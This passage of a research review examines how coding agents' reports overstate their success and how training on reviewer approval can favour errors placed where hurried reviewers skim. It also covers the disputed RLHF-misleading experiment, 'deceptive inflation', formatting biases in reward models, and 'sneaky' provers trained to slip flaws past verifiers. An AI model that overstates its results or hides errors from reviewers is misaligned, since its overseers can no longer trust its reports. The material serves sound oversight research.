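But evidence of checking is hard to judge from a pull request. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) built a tool to tell whether each kind of change came with a matching kind of test, and applied it to 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects. The tool reported that agents left fewer changes unchecked than humans did, although Dautovi and Wu had expected agents to leave more.

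A language model made three of the tool's four judgements after reading the pull request, including its description. The fourth came from a fixed rule that used only the files. After the researchers adjusted for size, linked issues and whether the change included tests, the agents' advantage shrank by between a third and three-fifths, and under the fixed rule it could have been zero. The researchers conclude that the model's judgements partly reflected how the work was presented. Human judgements weren't much more reliable, since two raters who labelled 25 pull requests agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

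### Reports that overstate what the agent did

Agents also report directly to the person who gave them the task. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 such reports, taken from real conversations between developers and agents, against the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports had more than one.

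This is far more than the 1.7% of pull requests with mismatched descriptions, but the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues looked for descriptions that were plainly about something other than the code, while Yang and colleagues checked individual claims, including whether each went beyond the evidence. Their figure also includes both small and serious mistakes. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than two people labelling independently.

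To see what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers analysed a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | Reporting "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13% | Reporting 14 to-do files when there were ten |
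| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | Presenting a possible cause of missing sound as the established one |
| Work credited to the wrong place | 8% | Calling a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the old one |

(Some claims had more than one problem.) Users challenge the errors they notice, and a fix that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenges.

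The agents that overstated their results had often done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and reported that it "should start normally". The plug-in froze the next time the user tried it. In both cases, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from tests that had really passed, so a reviewer who checked the test results would have found nothing wrong.

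This is a problem for reports that put the conclusion first. A writer would move a sentence such as "Done" or "The fix works" to the top, but in these cases that kind of sentence most often went beyond the evidence. The most prominent sentence is therefore the one that most needs checking, though Yang and colleagues didn't compare layouts.

After a user challenged the agent, fixing the error took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent work. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the time users spent reading, testing or typing, so the fixes took longer than the figures show. The figures also cover only errors that somebody caught.

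An automatic check could catch many of these claims before a person reads the report. The researchers built one, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, compares each with the agent's record and looks for the kinds of problem listed in the table. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra given only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims found | Flagged claims that really were unfaithful |
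|---|---|---|
| General request | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector would have missed about 60 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones. The model evidently does better when given specific problems to look for, as the human reviewers did when told to look for security problems. Some of the improvement may come from the detector using the same definitions as the people who labelled the claims, so it could do worse on claims labelled using different definitions.

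Such a check wouldn't flag the sentence about email matching in the customer database report, and GenAudit probably wouldn't either. But the check might flag "The company can switch to the new customer table tonight", since passing tests don't show that the right customers share an account. The employee would still have to work out why, but the warning would give them a reason to look for the matching rule before approving the switch.

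## Whether training can teach models to exploit skimming

When developers train a model on reviewers' approvals, errors that the reviewers missed count as good work. Over many rounds of training, this could produce models whose mistakes tend to fall where reviewers don't look, even if nobody planned it. The arithmetic behind this worry is simple, but there is little experimental evidence for it, and the main study is disputed.

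### How approval could favour late errors

Suppose a reviewer reads part *i* of a report with probability aᵢ, and catches an error they have read with probability d. The error survives the review with probability

1 − aᵢd.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the parts they read (d = 0.8). If they read the opening 90% of the time, an error there goes uncaught 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If they read the ending 30% of the time, an error there goes uncaught 76% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but the skimming experiments did find that people spend more time on the early parts of a text.

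Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate only the approved reports. At first, 80% of the model's reports are correct, 10% have an error in the opening and 10% have one in the ending. For simplicity, reviewers approve every correct report, and after each round of training the model produces the three kinds of report in exactly the same proportions as the approved set.

| Rounds of training | Correct reports | Error in the opening | Error in the ending | Miss rate | Faulty reports approved, per 100 |
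|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 52% | 10.4 |
| 1 | 88.5% | 3.1% | 8.4% | 63% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 70% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 94.6% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 74% | 4.0 |

Training makes this model better, and fewer errors get through. But reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Nearly all of these are now in the ending, because training removed errors from the opening much faster, not because it moved any. A company that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would see them fall by 85%, from 9.6 to 1.4 per 100 reports, while the true number fell by 73%.

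The outcome is worse when the model can't do the task. If every report contains an error, training can only change which errors appear. The miss rate still rises from 52% to 74% after three rounds, and because the number of faulty reports doesn't fall, more errors get through than before training.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system does. Let G be the true value of the system's work and B the value a person would estimate from the part they see. Training on that person's feedback rewards the system for raising B, and the person overestimates the work by

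E = max(0, B − G).

If this training leads to worse behaviour than the best available, the system must be making people overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would, sacrificing some real performance to make a good impression, or both. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, the agent gets better feedback by hiding them. They call this "deceptive inflation", though their definition doesn't require intent.

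The proof doesn't fit skimming exactly. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees, but a skimmer may read different pages on different days. It also assumes that the person doesn't know how the system tends to behave. Someone who knew its tendencies precisely and reasoned perfectly would allow for what they couldn't see, which would remove the incentive. A reviewer who knows that errors tend to come late could do something similar by starting at the end.

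Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, model a related problem in company accounts. In their model, investors overlook some of what a company discloses, so two reports containing the same facts can lead them to different valuations. A company can deliberately choose the more flattering presentation. Training an AI on reviewers' approval could also favor flattering presentations, even if nobody intends it.

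### Choosing passages at random

A company could remove the advantage of putting errors in the ending by choosing at random which passages a reviewer reads. If the opening and ending are equally long, the reviewer can read each of them 60% of the time with the same total effort. An error in either one then goes uncaught 52% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.8).

Random reading doesn't help at first if errors are spread evenly, since the average miss rate was already 52%. It helps during training because approval no longer depends on where an error is, so the miss rate stays at 52% instead of climbing towards 76%. If a reviewer reads the opening and the ending independently, random reading also raises the chance that they read both halves of a contradiction between the two, from 27% to 36%.

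However, a passage is harder to judge out of context, so d would probably fall. If all of a model's errors were in the ending, random reading would still beat the old habit as long as d stayed above 0.4. If the errors were spread evenly, any fall in d would make random reading worse than the old habit. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to always read the conclusion and pick the other passages at random after the agent has finished writing.

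Random reading also does not help with errors that people read and still miss. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues found for greenhouse gas tables, 60% coverage would miss about 51% of wrong digits and 81% of figures that broke a rule. Training on approval would therefore still favour mistakes like the email rule over typing errors. Random reading is so far a proposal based on calculations, and the training experiments below did not test it.

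### Selection, targeting and concealment

An argument that moves from "approval rewards missed errors" to "models hide their errors from us" can easily conflate three claims that need different evidence.

Selection means that training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers happen to miss. To show this effect, researchers need to measure how often reviewers miss errors before and after training, on tasks with known answers. They also need to compare the model with one trained on correctness, since any training that improves a model could leave only the errors that are harder to catch.

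Targeting means the model has learned something about where people look and applies it to new work. To detect it, researchers would have to record the position of every error. Even a clear shift towards the end would not be enough to show targeting, because long reports may go wrong late for other reasons, such as small mistakes building up. A better test would train two copies of a model, one with reviewers who see only the first half of each report and one with reviewers who see only the second half. If the first copy's errors on new tasks came late and the second's came early, the reviewers' reading habits would be the likely cause. AI reviewers could replace people in a cheap first version.

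Concealment means that the model recognises an error and hides it to avoid detection. Researchers would need to show that it recognises the error, perhaps by asking it to check the same report in a separate conversation. They would also need to show that it hides the error because of the review, for instance by finding that it admits the error to a reader who checks everything.

An omission alone is weak evidence that a model is exploiting skimming. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) show in *Attention Management* that when several issues compete for a reader's attention, even a sender who wants the reader to decide well may do best to leave something out. Like a good human writer, an agent may have left the email rule out of its summary to keep the reader's attention on other issues.

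Models can learn concealment if someone teaches it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits biases in reward models while hiding that it does so. Researchers built in this behaviour to test methods of finding hidden objectives, so it doesn't show that ordinary training on approval would produce it. Such training may have selected for the overstated reports that coding agents give their users, but nobody compared those agents before and after it.

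### Training on approval and the miss rate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on selection. The experiment compared how well people judged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn a reward that stands in for human approval.

They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 reviewers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students.
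- In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run tests of their own.

Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were checking. To compare miss rates fairly, the researchers used only questions that both versions got wrong.

Asking people to judge every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had written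 an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This programming stand-in agreed with reviewers' judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as reviewers agreed with each other (0.63).

The trained models were barely more often correct, but people approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after |
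|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The increases in the miss rate given in the paper's abstract, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate rose by about 60% on both tasks. The share of all judgements that were wrong also rose, so any drop in false alarms did not make up for the extra misses. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

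Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in the miss rate. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible reviewers don't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of individual reviewers, depending on the setting, did worse after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, using a perfect record of the right answers, the miss rate rose much less, as expected if selection caused the rise.

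### How the outputs changed

Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. Some switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or gave irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued more consistently, made subtler mistakes, and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, for example, it supported a wrong answer with quotations and precise figures for the gain to the British economy. The reviewer cited the figures as a reason to agree.

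After training, the model's programs were harder to follow, with more tangled conditions and fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that let a reader check one step at a time. They also contained fewer of the lines that reviewers check first because those lines often crash. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed them. One faulty program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set.

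Layout therefore had some effect in the programming task, if the structure of code counts as layout. Nothing suggests that the order of the text mattered in the reading task. The arguments printed in the paper open with the chosen answer both before and after training, so putting the conclusion first can't explain the difference. Wen and colleagues did not record where the errors were in each output, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned to place errors where reviewers skim.

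The experiment also doesn't really test skimming of the model's output, because reviewers could read everything the model wrote but had little time to check it against the source. At 225 words a minute, they could read about 675 words in three minutes. That would easily cover a short argument, but less than a fifth of a typical passage, which had about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). The employee would be in the same position with a one-page report and no time to open the database.

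The experiment also doesn't support the claim that the model was hiding an aim. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance. The model may have had no hidden aim to detect, or the detector may not have been good enough.

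### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the reading task. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, in GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward models didn't get the passages at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward couldn't favour it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

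This resembles the hopeless task in the illustration, where every report contains an error. Training couldn't make the answers right, so it could only make them more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to a newer model, asked it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they brought back the missing text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas it had fallen as the reward rose when they ran the original code. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the newer model or the step-by-step prompt must explain part of the difference.

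The programming task had milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

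The same version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions either choice.

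The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model. A very hurried reviewer may never open the source, and a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of this. The reply is much less convincing about the model that wrote the answers. An agent that has merged two databases has seen the data and can often get approval by doing the work correctly. Removing that option makes misleading arguments seem a more natural result of training than they probably are.

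But the replication doesn't refute selection, because nobody repeated the human study. After the corrected training, 28 answers in 100 were still wrong, and these may have been harder to catch than the original errors. If reviewers missed 70% of them, as in the original experiment, about 20 wrong answers per 100 would get through. Before training, 51 in 100 were wrong, and at a miss rate of 47%, about 24 would have gotten through. As in the illustration, training could make the remaining errors harder to catch and still reduce the number that people accept.

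That leaves the programming result as the best evidence for selection. It is weaker than it first appears, because it comes from ten reviewers and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they question how strongly it shows up in standard training with hired reviewers.

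### Lists, bold type and length

Models can also learn reviewers' preferences about format during training. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, such as bold type, and asked GPT-4 and several reward models to choose between them. An unbiased judge would pick the version with the feature about half the time. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

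| Judge | Chose the version with bold type | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The preference for lists is common but not universal. It can grow stronger even when developers are trying to remove other biases, as it did when they trained OffsetBias from FsfairX.

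People share some of these preferences, though less strongly than GPT-4 does. In nearly 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold type and lists. The compared answers also differed in content, so some of the longer ones may simply have been better.

A small amount of biased data can give a reward model a strong bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed bold type and lists, and it preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons in which the bold version won (0.7% of the data) raised this to 88%. A similar number of comparisons that favoured lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

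Language models trained with such reward models used more bold type and lists. The effect was stronger when the language model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training, because it could keep finding formats that scored well. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the format of an answer is usually easier than improving its content.

None of this shows that the formatting hides errors. The danger is that a reward model that generally favors bold type will reward it equally whether the bold marks the email rule or a reassuring test result. Zhang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it looked more polished.

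Developers can reduce these biases when they know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for format, and used only the quality score. The preference for bold type fell from 89% to about 50%, and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard test. Deleting every comparison that contained bold type or lists also worked, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. These were fairly small models from 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the private reward models that leading companies use today.

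The two-score method needs something to count, such as bold words. Errors in passages that reviewers skip are much harder to count, because someone has to find them first.

### Reward models that need only the opening

The closest evidence on position comes from Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut off the ends of answers in preference datasets and trained small reward models on the rest. They then used RewardBench, a standard test, to measure how often each model picked the better of two answers.

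| Share of each answer kept | Accuracy with Skywork data | Accuracy with RLHFlow data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 66.0% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| First 33% | not given | 62.4% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | not given |

The second half of the answers added nothing, and with one dataset it did harm. People and AI judges may decide which answer they prefer from the opening, or good answers may usually be good from the first line, so that the opening predicts the rest. Only the first explanation would make an error near the end likely to go unnoticed. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by putting the same error early in one copy of a good answer and late in another, then comparing how far the reward model's score drops.

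Qi and colleagues also found that training on preferences changed a language model's word choices most at the start of its answers and less later on. This fits the illustration, in which training cleans up the opening and mostly leaves the ending alone. But they measured changes in wording and didn't count errors. Later words also depend on earlier ones, so a model that starts differently may need little further change to continue well.

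Reward models built from records of how people read, like the one that predicted preferences from mouse and eye movements, could more directly pass on information about where people look.

### Training models to be easy to check

Researchers have also tried to train models to write output that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes checking these solutions as checking the original model's. Training can therefore make a model's output harder to check even when it doesn't reward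 approval.

Their remedy is a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller one that checks them, the verifier. Each round works like this:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the same prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
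4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stop working.

Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution and reject every wrong solution that a model like the prover could write. In the survival model, no error would then survive, wherever it was placed, so placement would bring no advantage. In practice, training only moves verifiers closer to this ideal. The game worked best when the verifier was trained with very roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

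To see whether this helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they were as good at judging these as at judging the original model's solutions, and the trained model solved far more problems than the original. This is the best evidence that training can make AI work easier for hurried people to check.

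Training the model to write easy-to-check solutions raised its accuracy only about half as much as training it for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. In 100 solutions, the easy-to-check model makes 40 errors and the other makes 20, so fewer errors get past reviewers with the easy-to-check model only if they miss its errors at less than half the rate they miss the other's. The contractors made a little over half as many mistakes with readable solutions, so the easier checking and the lower accuracy may roughly cancel out. This estimate is loose because the contractors' mistakes include false alarms as well as misses.

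### What the sneaky solutions looked like

Training rewards the sneaky role for errors that escape notice. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution found that Shawna is 9 but then multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. As with the email rule, this later error is harder to spot because all the arithmetic after it is correct.

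Flaws also became more concentrated. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small pieces of the sneaky solutions. The worst piece of each solution stayed bad, but the average piece improved. Someone who reads a random 40% of the steps has a 78% chance of seeing at least one flawed step if there are three, but only a 40% chance if there is one. Training could therefore make errors harder to find by skimming, even without moving them to any particular part of the solution.

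In a pilot study, ten people with one minute per solution also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. The model had instructions to insert a subtle flaw and not point it out, so the sneaky role shows what a model can learn to do, not what ordinary training would teach it.

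Another version of the experiment was closer to ordinary training on approval, because the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. With weak verifiers, it learned to produce convincing wrong answers, and accuracy fell below 20%. But the human pilot found no significant change from round to round in how well people judged its solutions, so answers that fool a small model may not fool people. This pilot had the same flaws, so it is weak evidence against Wen and colleagues' result.

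### Separating the work from the explanation

The legibility tax may come partly from training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions checkable. Kim and Lee instead trained one model to solve the problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
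|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, and the translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds. But Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so nobody knows whether they help a hurried reviewer catch errors. Kim and Lee also used small, old models, and their single model did far worse than the one Kirchner and colleagues had trained. They suggest that it may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a separate translator.

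The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator still had to present those wrong answers. Reviewers are protected from these errors only if the verifier has become hard to fool and whatever exposes an error to the verifier also exposes it to reviewers.

Prover-verifier games also need problems with known answers, at least during training, which suits school mathematics better than most of the work people give to agents. In mathematics, a clear proof is enough, however the solver reached the answer. But a report on merged customer records has to include how the agent matched them, and a translator that only has to keep the final answer could leave that out.
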